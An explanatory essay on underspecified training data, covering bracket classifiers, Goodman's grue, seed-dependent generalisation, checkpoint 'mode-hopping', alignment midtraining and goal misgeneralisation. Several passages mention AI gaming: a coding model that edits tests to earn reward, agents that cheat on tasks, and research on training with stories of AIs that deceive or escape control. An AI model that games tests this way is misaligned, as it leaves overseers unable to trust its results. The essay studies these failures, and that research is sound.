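# Underspecified training data: when a model's correct generalisations are reliable and when they are lucky

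## When training examples fit more than one rule

Machine learning produces computer programs from examples. To get a program that recognises pneumonia on X-rays, a developer collects X-rays that doctors have labelled and runs a procedure that searches for a program whose outputs match the labels. The developer doesn't have to write down what pneumonia looks like. Researchers call the resulting program a model, and say it generalises when it also answers correctly on inputs outside the examples.

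Training examples usually fit more than one rule. A model may learn a rule that matches the developer's on every example but differs from it elsewhere. Until the model receives an input for which the two rules give different answers, its answers are correct, and nobody can tell from them that anything is wrong. Whether those correct answers are reliable or lucky is partly a question for statistics and partly one for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how knowing something differs from happening to be right about it.

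The *intended concept* is the rule, category or goal the developer wanted the model to learn. An *alternative concept* is a different one that fits the training data just as well.

### Fitting a model to examples

Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that training adjusts these weights when the network makes mistakes, so that its performance improves. No one specifies which features the network should detect. In a network that processes images, the early layers may come to respond to edges and the later ones to faces, because those responses reduced the error.

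D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, put this in the notation of statistics. The examples are pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its correct label. They come from a *training distribution* $P$, which fixes how often each kind of pair turns up. A loss function $\ell$ gives a penalty for any gap between the model's output $f(x)$ and the label $y$, and training looks for a model $f$ with a low average penalty, or risk:

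$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$

The risk depends only on the model's outputs, so two models that give the same outputs on everything in $P$ have the same risk, even if they compute those outputs differently. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) starts from this point to argue that tests alone cannot give assurance about widely deployed AI systems, because models that perform equally well in training can have quite different internal computations and so behave differently elsewhere.

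Large language models go through several rounds of training. Developers first train them on a vast body of text, then train them further on sample answers or by rewarding the outputs they want. Each round uses different material, but still adjusts the weights so that the model does better on that material.

### What a held-out test measures

A model could do well on its training examples by memorising them. Developers therefore set some of the data aside before training and test the model on it afterwards. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "simple trick" that machine learning depends on. This *held-out test* uses unseen examples from the same distribution as the training data.

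The score is the model's average error on the held-out examples. The developer wants to know the average error the model would make on an endless supply of new examples. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions under which the score is a valid estimate of that error. The held-out examples must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; they must be independent samples from a single distribution; and there must be enough of them.

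If a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 held-out examples, then with 95% confidence its error rate on the distribution they were drawn from is below about 0.3%. The model could still fail every time on a kind of input that makes up one case in 10,000, because a test of 1,000 examples has about a 90% chance of containing no such case. If the distribution leaves out that kind of input altogether, no number of held-out examples will reveal the failure.

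D'Amour and colleagues describe passing a held-out test as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from $P$. The contract is useful, but it covers only average performance and doesn't apply to data from other distributions.

An *out-of-distribution input* is an input of a kind that is absent or very rare in the training distribution. The boundary is partly a matter of choice. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, count an input as out-of-distribution when it is unlikely under the data of a given training stage, for instance when its probability falls below some threshold. A programming request in an odd format may then be in-distribution for the first training stage but out-of-distribution for a later one. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*,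 distinguish four kinds of data that are called out-of-distribution, and warn that people may mistake progress on some for progress on all.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that a model cannot generalise to data that bear no resemblance to its training data. The model may also give no sign that an input is unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs, which may confidently classify an airplane as one or the other.

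### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained classifiers that read a string of round brackets and output "true" to accept it or "false" to reject it. Suppose the developer's intended concept is to accept a string exactly when its brackets nest properly, so that every closing bracket closes one that is already open and none stays open at the end. The alternative concept is to accept a string exactly when it has as many opening as closing brackets, in any order.

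Write $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ for the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ characters of a string of length $n$. The two rules are then:

- Equal numbers: $o(n) = c(n)$.
- Proper nesting: $o(n) = c(n)$, and also $o(j) \geq c(j)$ for every $j$ from 1 to $n$.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) draw each string as a path that steps up at "(" and down at ")". A string has equal numbers of each parenthesis if its path ends at the height where it began. It is properly nested if the path also never dips below that height.

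| String | Height after each character | Proper nesting (intended) | Equal numbers (alternative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | accept | accept |
| (() | 1, 2, 1 | reject | reject |
| )( | −1, 0 | reject | accept |

The string ")(" is a *separating input*, meaning that the intended and alternative rules give different answers on it. The rules agree on the other two strings, so neither those strings nor any number of others like them can help distinguish the rules.

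Every properly nested string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model that just counts brackets will never wrongly reject a string. Its only mistakes are accepting strings that have equal numbers but don't nest properly.

Li and colleagues built their training set so that every string passes both rules or neither. It holds 200,000 different strings of even length, up to 40 brackets long, half to be accepted and half to be rejected. To make the rejected half, they generated brackets at random and discarded any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Without this step, the set would have contained many strings that pass one rule and fail the other, since about 16% of all possible strings of 20 brackets have equal numbers but don't nest properly. With those strings removed, either rule could achieve perfect accuracy, and the 270 classifiers that Li and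 colleagues trained did not all learn the same one.

Real data can have such a gap without anyone intending it. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) describes a hospital that trains a Covid detector on chest X-rays, with Covid-negative images from one public collection and Covid-positive images from another. The collections also differ in how much space appears above the patients' shoulders. In this data, "shows Covid" and "comes from the second collection" pick out the same images, so a model can gain accuracy by recognising the collection. An X-ray of a patient without Covid, framed like those in the Covid-positive collection, would separate the two rules.

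An out-of-distribution input does not necessarily separate the rules. A properly nested string of 60 brackets is longer than anything in Li and colleagues' training set, yet both rules accept it. A model might well misclassify it because of its length, but that would be a different failure from having learned to count. Conversely, ")(" does separate the rules, though it is short and plain, and only someone who knows what the training set left out would see it as unusual.

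### A correct answer, a reliable model, and knowledge

Suppose two models have been trained on such data. The nesting model applies the intended rule and the counting model applies the alternative, both without error. Both have perfect held-out scores, and both correctly accept the string "(())". Are both models reliable?

In Vandenburgh's usage, a model is reliable if a high proportion of its outputs are correct. That proportion depends on the inputs. On strings from the training distribution, both models are right every time. On random strings of 20 brackets, the nesting model is still right every time, but the counting model is right about 84% of the time. On a test that consists only of separating inputs, the counting model is always wrong. The claim that the counting model is reliable can therefore be checked only if it specifies the inputs.

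Even a model that is highly reliable on the right population may not give people what they want from an answer. Vandenburgh considers a disease that 2% of patients have. A model that labels everyone healthy is correct for 98% of them, but its verdict on each patient has nothing to do with that patient. He also uses an old example from philosophy, in which a man looks at a stopped clock that shows 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14. The man's belief is true, and reading clocks is normally a good way to tell the time, but few would say that he knows what time it is. Knowledge seems to require some connection between the grounds of a belief and the fact it is about. The safety condition, a popular way to spell out this connection, requires that the belief could not easily have been false.

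A model can give some correct answers on a sound basis and others on a poor one, and a single verdict on the whole model will hide the difference. The counting model, for example, rejects "(()" because the numbers of opening and closing brackets are unequal, which rules out proper nesting in any string. It accepts "(())" because the numbers are equal, but they are also equal in ")(", which is not properly nested. Counting gives the right answer for "(())" because this is the kind of string that the training data contained.

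Not everyone agrees that the basis for a model's correct answers matters. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is likely to produce true beliefs. On this view, a model's odd internal workings are a problem only insofar as they cause errors in actual use. Vandenburgh replies that trusting a model means believing its outputs without further inquiry and acting on them, and that this requires knowledge. The disagreement has little practical importance as long as no inputs turn up on which the rules give different answers, since both sides will count the same number of errors. It matters more when someone has to decide whether to rely on the model without being sure which inputs will turn up.

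### Whose knowledge is in question

The discussion so far has not specified who is supposed to know that "(())" nests properly. The candidates include the model, the user who relies on its answer, and the developer who vouches for it.

Whether models have beliefs is disputed, and the idea seems far-fetched for a bracket classifier with some 100,000 weights. Li and colleagues mention instrumentalism, a position in the philosophy of mind on which beliefs may not be real even in people, though talking about them can still help predict what a person will do. One can take the same attitude to models. For most purposes it is enough to ask whether the rule behind an answer would have led to a wrong answer in similar cases, which makes sense to ask whether or not the model believes anything.

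Vandenburgh treats a model's output as evidence on which a user can base beliefs, somewhat like a thermometer reading or a witness's testimony. Neither comparison quite fits, because thermometers are well understood and witnesses can answer for what they say, while neural networks are not well understood and cannot answer for their outputs. A user who accepts the model's verdict on "(())" without checking the string is relying on something other than the verdict itself, usually the developer's word.

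The developer vouches for something more general than any single answer, such as "this model accepts a string exactly when its brackets nest properly". Freiesleben and Zezulka insist that such a claim never follows from a score alone. It also requires further assumptions, for which the developer must provide separate evidence. In the bracket case, the claim requires the false assumption that no other rule would have earned the same score.

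A model can follow the right rule even when its developer's evidence doesn't show that it does. Suppose that training happened to produce the nesting model and that the developer ran only a held-out test. The model's answers rest on the right rule, but the counting model would have earned the same perfect score, and the developer would have given the same assurance. D'Amour and Heller (2021) observe in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* that under standard practice developers often treat two such models as equivalent. A user who relies on the developer's assurance can't tell which model they have either.

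Conversely, a developer can know that the verdict on "(())" is right even though the model never learned the intended concept. The developer may have found out that the model counts, and may also know that the user's strings come from a program that only produces strings like those in the training set, where counting gives the right verdict. Users of large commercial models can seldom reason this way. As Wang and colleagues note, the training data of such models are often undisclosed or only partly disclosed, so an outsider cannot tell which inputs the training distribution left out.

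## What training data leave open, and what settles it

The counting model and the nesting model from the bracket example both get a perfect held-out score, so a procedure that selects models only by that score could return either. Researchers call such a procedure underspecified. Something other than the score then determines which model the developer gets, and in many experiments chance has played a large part.

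### Models that a held-out test cannot rank

D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification for a whole training pipeline, which includes the data, the type of model and the search procedure. The pipeline picks a model $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidates, such as all possible settings of a network's weights, by looking for a low risk $R_P(f)$ on the training distribution $P$. Often many candidates come about equally close to the lowest possible risk. These form the near-optimal set $\mathcal{F}^*$. If $\varepsilon$ is a difference in risk too small to matter, one way to write the set is:

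$\mathcal{F}^* = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \leq \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \varepsilon\}$

A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different models in $\mathcal{F}^*$. A held-out test estimates $R_P(f)$, which is nearly the same for every model in the set, so the test cannot rank them.

Underspecification does harm only when the members of $\mathcal{F}^*$ disagree on inputs that matter in use but that $P$ rarely or never supplies.

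D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of epidemics that has only two unknowns. In a population of $N$ people, $S$ are still susceptible and $I$ are infected. The transmission rate is $\beta$, and people stay infectious for $D$ days on average:

$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta \frac{I}{N} S - \frac{I}{D}$

Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so $S \approx N$ and the equation reduces to $dI/dt \approx (\beta - 1/D)\,I$. Infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early case counts determine only that rate. The rate is 0.2 a day both when $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. Yet about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and under 5% in the second.

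When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to the early part of a simulated epidemic, the forecast depended on the arbitrary value of $D$ at which the search started. Some forecasts fitted the early cases equally well but had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. This happened even though the model had the right equations, the same ones that generated the simulated cases. Epidemiologists deal with the problem by using outside knowledge, such as studies of the virus in patients to estimate $D$ and surveys of social contacts to estimate $\beta$.

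### Spurious features, wrong rewards and vague requests

Some failures look like underspecification but have a different cause. In a structural failure, a rule that uses a spurious feature does better on the training distribution than the intended concept. A spurious feature is one that correlates with the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. If the doctors knew things that the photograph doesn't show, the model with the lowest risk has to use the ink. Retraining won't fix this, so the developer has to change the data or the training objective.

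With underspecification, by contrast, $\mathcal{F}^*$ includes a model that follows the intended concept, but the pipeline may return a different one. Vandenburgh's Covid detector, trained on X-rays from two collections with different framing, could be an example of either underspecification or structural failure. If the lungs in every image show clearly whether the patient has Covid, a model can get a perfect score by using either the lungs or the framing, and the data don't determine which it uses. If some Covid patients have lungs that look healthy, the framing predicts the labels better than the lungs do, and the failure is structural.

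A wrongly specified reward is a mistake in the scoring. Suppose a developer rewards a coding model whenever its program passes some tests, and the model earns rewards by editing the tests. Anyone who inspected the training episodes could see that unwanted behaviour was being rewarded. Under pure underspecification, the same inspection would find no mistake, because every label is correct and every reward is deserved.

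A vague request, such as "make this shorter", leaves unclear what one user wants on one occasion, and the model can ask. A developer usually can't resolve an ambiguity in training data this way, because nobody has noticed that the data fit two rules.

### Goodman's emeralds

Li and colleagues deliberately removed the strings that would have distinguished nesting from counting. In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that no finite body of evidence can rule out every rule but one, which would mean that even a larger and more varied training set leaves more than one rule possible.

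Goodman's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* presents it, concerns a gemmologist. Every emerald examined before some future time $t$ has been green, which seems to support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Goodman then defines a thing as *grue* if it is examined before $t$ and is green, or is not examined before $t$ and is blue. Every emerald the gemmologist has examined is therefore grue as well as green, so the same observations support "all emeralds are grue" to the same degree. But the first hypothesis predicts that the first emerald examined after $t$ will be green, while the second predicts that it will be blue. Anyone can define endless other words of this kind, each with its own prediction.

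This differs from the older problem of induction, in which David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. As *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) explains, Goodman accepted that nothing justifies it. He asked instead why people treat some statements as legitimate conjectures and others as illegitimate when the evidence supports them equally.

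Goodman argued that "grue" is not defective just because its definition refers to a time. He defined a companion word, *bleen*, for things that are examined before $t$ and blue, or not so examined and green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before $t$ and grue, or not so examined and bleen", so for that speaker the definition of "green" refers to a time. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so their form gives no reason to prefer one.

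Rules like grue exist for any training set that leaves some inputs out. Li and colleagues' longest strings had 40 brackets, so their data also fit the rule "accept a string of up to 40 brackets if it nests properly, and a longer one only if it starts with a closing bracket". The limit of 40 corresponds to the time $t$ in the definition of grue. Testing the model on more strings from the training distribution can't distinguish this rule from proper nesting, just as examining more emeralds before $t$ can't distinguish grue from green.

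The rules that fit the training data are easy to count when the inputs are finite. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) studies functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or a no, so there are $2^7 = 128$ possible inputs. If a learner has seen the correct outputs for 100 of them, the outputs for the other 28 could each be yes or no, and $2^{28}$ functions, or about 268 million, fit everything it has seen. Exactly half of those functions return "yes" on any given unseen input, so a learner that gave them all equal weight could do no better than chance on the unseen inputs.

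The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this result by showing that, averaged over all possible functions, no learner predicts unseen outputs better than any other. To learn anything, a learner must favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Whatever makes it do so is its *inductive bias*. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* credits Tom Mitchell with pointing out in 1980 that learning requires such a bias, and that it must reflect some knowledge about the data.

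### Preferring the simpler rule

Goodman's answer was that people favour "green" because they have used it in many predictions, both successful and unsuccessful, and have hardly ever used "grue". He called this *entrenchment*, which is a product of human habit. The philosopher W. V. Quine added an evolutionary explanation, that people's sense of what resembles what helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Neural networks have no such ancestry. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that image classifiers use some features that people find incomprehensible, and raises the possibility that networks start from an entirely different sense of similarity. A developer therefore can't assume that a network will favour the rule that seems natural to people.

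The best-known general answer is Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest rule that fits. One way to make "simple" exact is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Few strings are simple in this sense, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than themselves. Yet *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that the datasets people care about compress well. It also reports that language models favour sequences with short descriptions, even before training, when their weights are random.

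A preference for simplicity can be useful despite the no-free-lunch theorems. It gains nothing on average over all possible functions, but real problems don't seem to be spread evenly over those functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* points out that a learner with this preference can do much better than chance if there is reason to expect the true rule to be less complex than it could be.

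This is still not a sufficient answer, partly because simplicity depends on the choice of language. Scott Aaronson discusses this problem in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). In a language with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, the hypothesis that emeralds stay green becomes the clumsy "all emeralds are grue before January 1, 2030, and then bleen afterwards". Kolmogorov complexity measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program, and switching programming languages changes that length by at most a fixed amount. This amount matters less as the data grow, but for any particular finite dataset it may be larger than the difference in length between the two rules. Aaronson replies that people who choose basic concepts that don't fit the world's structure should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions. That seems right, but it relies on already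 knowing something about that structure, and Aaronson doesn't regard the riddle as solved.

The second reason, which matters more to a developer, is that the intended rule may not be the simplest one. Counting brackets requires one comparison at the end of the string, while checking nesting requires that comparison and a further check at every position. Occam's razor eliminates the rule that changes at 40 brackets and almost all the other strange rules that fit the data, but of the two sensible rules left, it favours counting, which is the wrong one here.

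### Retraining the same model with another random seed

Training a neural network involves random choices, including its starting weights and the order of the training examples. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. If the data and the rest of the pipeline don't determine which rule the network learns, changing the seed may change the rule.

D'Amour and colleagues turned this into a test. They trained the same model several times with different seeds or other small changes and confirmed that the held-out scores barely differed. They then gave every copy a stress test, which checks a property that held-out tests do not measure, for instance by scoring subgroups separately, shifting the data or altering individual inputs. If the copies differ much more on the stress test than on the held-out test, and the held-out scores don't predict which copies will do well on the stress test,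 the pipeline has left that property open. The method can miss some open properties, because a few dozen retrained copies are a small sample of $\mathcal{F}^*$.

One of their case studies used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier. The BiT copies shared the same initial training on some 300 million other images and differed only in their later training. The stress tests included corrupted versions of the ImageNet photographs and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

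| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy between copies of ResNet-50 trained from different random seeds was more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of its accuracy on pixelated ones. Still, the seed explains only part of the failure. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average and BiT's by about 31, while copies of each model typically differed by only a few points.

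In another case study, the seed affected what the model relied on. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, five times. They then *fine-tuned* each result 20 times, which means they trained it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. This gave them 100 models that rate how similar two sentences are, and the models' ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. To test whether the models used gender as a shortcut, the researchers checked whether they rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between this gap in ratings and the actual share of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, and had little to do with how accurate they were. A model could therefore do the task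 well without relying heavily on gender, but nothing in the training pipeline ensured this.

On a related task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run tended to rely on gender to a similar degree. Pretraining had evidently partly determined how much they would rely on it.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of a small added output layer and the order of the training examples.

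On unseen examples of the same kind as the training data, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They tended to make the same mistakes. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong. McCoy and colleagues then used a test in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, but the second doesn't follow. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". A model that treats shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other will get these wrong. When the subject and object were swapped in this way, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

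Guessing would have scored 50%, so even the best copy did only modestly better than chance. The runs differed in how heavily they relied on shared words, and didn't divide into some that had learned the grammar and others that hadn't. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many points that fit the training data about equally well, and that a network with only weak biases of its own may finish at any of them. Their training data were ordinary English sentences from which nobody had deliberately removed the separating inputs, unlike the bracket data used by Li and colleagues.

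### When the rest of the data tips the balance

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied what makes one outcome more likely than another. They trained small language models from scratch to turn English statements into questions. The correct rule is to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A simpler rule, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first, gives the same result here. The rules give different results for a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary belongs to the clause "who doesn't sing". Moving it produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

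All the questions in the training data fitted both rules. But the models also practised repeating statements, and Qin and colleagues could include statements with a clause in the middle, like the one about the unicorn that doesn't sing. They kept the question examples the same, varied the statements, and trained 50 models with different seeds on each mixture. Every model answered all of the ordinary test questions correctly. When none of the statements had a clause in the middle, all 50 models failed to learn the main-auxiliary rule. When every statement had one, most models learned the rule. The statements the models practised repeating had changed which rule they applied to questions.

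With mixed data, the seed mattered more. Qin and colleagues recorded each model's accuracy on separating inputs every 2,000 training steps. In some runs, accuracy swung up and down until the end. The runs that settled finished at either 100% or 0%, because the model had adopted one rule or the other and applied it everywhere. The results also depended on how many different sentence structures appeared among the statements. With fewer than five, the models memorised the structures they had seen. With between five and 20, training tended to be unstable, and with 50 or more, the models reliably adopted a general rule.

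The seed test can miss underspecification. The 50 models that all failed had learned the same rule, so D'Amour and colleagues' method would have found little sign of it. The failure wasn't structural either, because the intended rule fitted the training questions perfectly. The data left the choice of rule open, and the models' inductive bias settled it the same way each time. Getting the same behaviour after retraining shows a developer that the behaviour doesn't depend much on the seed, but not that it follows the intended concept.

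Qin and colleagues used models with at most six layers and a vocabulary of 72 words, and they warn that their results may not carry over to larger models trained on many tasks. But other work supports the general point that the odds depend on the pipeline. In Li and colleagues' bracket experiments, for example, the number of layers and a training setting called weight decay influenced which rule a classifier learned.

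### Larger models and sudden abilities

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether chance matters less in larger models. They were studying *emergent abilities*, skills that seem to appear suddenly once a model reaches a certain size. Developers usually train only one model of each size. If runs of the same size split into those that have the skill and those that lack it, a gradual rise in the share that have it as models get larger can look like a sudden jump.

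Their first experiments trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs did fall into two groups, one successful and one not. As the models grew, the most common result jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs rose fairly smoothly. There was also a real threshold at three layers. Models with fewer layers never succeeded and some with three did, although most runs succeeded only in considerably larger models.

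Critics of emergence have argued that the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which counts an answer with one wrong digit as a complete failure. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure of error and still found the two groups.

For a more realistic case, the researchers took Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, replaced part of the final layers with random weights and trained it further. They did this 80 times. The extra training data were mostly news text, with some multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, runs of the smaller model, with half a billion weights, split into two groups. One group could hardly answer in the required format, and the other did about as well as guessing or better. The larger model, with 1.5 billion weights, did at least about as well as guessing in every run. Here size did reduce the role of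 chance, although the models were mostly relearning how to answer a multiple-choice question.

On the English question task, greater size instead made models more consistent, but not always correct. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 models of each size on data that mostly favoured the main-auxiliary rule. Three-layer models scored around 70% on separating inputs, which means they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

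### One language model at successive moments

These experiments compared separate training runs. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found comparable changes within a single run. They used OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of large language models whose developers have released *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved during training. The larger OLMo3 model has 32 billion weights, and the larger Apertus model has 70 billion.

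Most of their tests put a small ambiguous dataset into the prompt. One prompt listed sums with their answers, such as 8 − 7 = 1, then 1 + 1 = 2, then 192 − 189 = 3. The answers are correct, but they also count up by one. The model then had to complete 68 − 60. It would answer 8 if it did the arithmetic, or the next number in the sequence if it continued the count. Both rules fit the prompt, so the answer depends on the model's existing bias.

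That bias was unstable. OLMo3-32B got 81% of these questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one), none right at 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% right at 2.21 trillion. It lost and recovered the behaviour within about 40 billion tokens, under 2% of its training up to that point. Wen and colleagues found similar swings in tests with other tempting patterns, including a run of identical answers, film reviews with their positive and negative labels swapped, and puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer. They call this *mode-hopping*.

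They checked several other explanations:

- Perhaps the models' scores are noisy on any test. On ten common datasets, though, the same checkpoints performed steadily.
- The swings might come from all-or-nothing scoring or from trouble with the answer format. For the tests with fixed answer options, Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to the right and wrong options, and the swings remained.
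- Large training steps can make a model bounce around a good solution. But one more training step hardly changed the answers, even with an unusually large step size, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them.
- The models might not have had enough training. In fact they had seen between 9 and 90 times as much text as a common rule of thumb recommends for their size.
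- A change in the kind of training text could have caused the swings. To rule this out, Wen and colleagues used only checkpoints from the general stage of training, which drew its text in random order from a single mixture.

Their explanation is that the general rule and the shallow pattern rely on different circuits in the network, which compete for limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which one prevails. They have some direct evidence for the role of the text. When they continued training one checkpoint on text selected because it had favoured the arithmetic rule, the model settled on that rule, and when they used text selected because it had favoured counting, it settled on counting. The experiment was small and used a single test, and the account of competing circuits remains a conjecture.

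Larger models did better, but the reason is not entirely clear. OLMo3-32B applied the general rule more often than the version with 7 billion weights, which on some tasks never stopped following the shallow pattern. The large models had similar swings on harder tasks. A checkpoint that did well on one dataset was somewhat more likely to do well on others if the model was large. But larger models use more computation per training token, and when Wen and colleagues compared models after equal computation, the large ones had no advantage.

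The instability also affected later training. Wen and colleagues used their tests to pick a strong checkpoint of OLMo3-32B, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and a weak one, at 4.9 trillion. After the same further training in mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on a set of difficult science questions and the later one 29.8%. After general training that included some safety examples, the earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of attempts to elicit a harmful answer by supplying its opening words, and the later one resisted 21%. The same fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints behave worse on unrelated questions and others slightly better. Developers normally use the last checkpoint, but it was not the one that did best.

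Wen and colleagues also used their checkpoints to test whether simpler solutions generalise better. They estimated the complexity of each checkpoint's solution in several ways from the network's internal activity and its gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights. When they took the best layer for each measure, the average correlations with good generalisation were between 0.35 and 0.56, but picking the best layer gave about 0.4 even for a random measure. Some checkpoints that generalised well had simple solutions by these measures, and others had complex ones. A developer therefore cannot yet find the better-generalising checkpoint by choosing the simpler one. The result doesn't refute Occam's razor, because none of these measures is Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute in general.

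### Trying to set the bias in advance

If training data on one task can influence how a model generalises on another, developers might use such data to steer a model before they train it for its job. One proposal is to use this approach to shape how AI systems treat the people who use and oversee them. Language models' training data include a great deal of text about AI, some of it about machines that deceive people or escape their control. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that training on made-up documents about badly behaved AI systems made models behave worse, and that documents about well-behaved ones made them behave better.

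In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI researchers tried to reproduce this under conditions closer to those of a commercial model. *Midtraining* is a stage between the initial training on general text and the later training on particular skills. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The first trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents in which an AI chooses the good action, the second trained on the same number in which it chooses the bad action, and the third skipped midtraining. Each set of documents came to about 340 million tokens. All three versions then received the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, but no safety training, which might have hidden differences between them.

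On multiple-choice questions taken from the same scenarios as the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. The differences were smaller still on questions drawn from a textbook. In conversations, the version trained on good examples and the version trained on bad ones behaved about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. One possible reason is that both sets of documents made the topic more prominent for the model, regardless of how the stories ended. When the models acted as agents, for instance on programming tasks that they could only pass by cheating, the three versions did not differ significantly on average. On some tests the version trained on bad examples did best, and the researchers have no good explanation for this.

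OpenAI describes the results as preliminary. They come from one model and one style of document, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. The models may also have detected that they were being tested. Even so, the results make it doubtful that stories about good behaviour are enough to determine how a model will act in situations unlike the stories. Other results suggest that earlier training can leave a lasting bias. D'Amour and colleagues' BERT models still showed effects of their first round of training after fine-tuning, and Wen and colleagues' two checkpoints still differed after identical further training. In both cases the difference came from general pretraining on large amounts of text, and nobody had designed it.

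## Learning the wrong concept and pursuing the wrong goal

A model that has learned an alternative concept looks correct until it receives an input on which that concept and the intended one give different answers. The counting model, for instance, applies the same rule to "(())" and ")(" but is right only about the first. Underspecified training data fits both concepts, so the misgeneralisation shows only on inputs like the second.

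*Concept misgeneralisation* occurs when a model is trained on data that fits the intended concept but applies a different concept to new inputs. *Goal misgeneralisation* is the corresponding failure in a system that acts. The system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

### Lost abilities and faulty rewards

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between losing an ability and misusing one. The example is an agent, a program that chooses actions, that moves around a simulated landscape with coloured spheres. Developers trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The agent earned a reward for each sphere it visited in the right order and a penalty for each it visited out of order. The order changed between episodes,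 but the landscape often contained a partner that knew it, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

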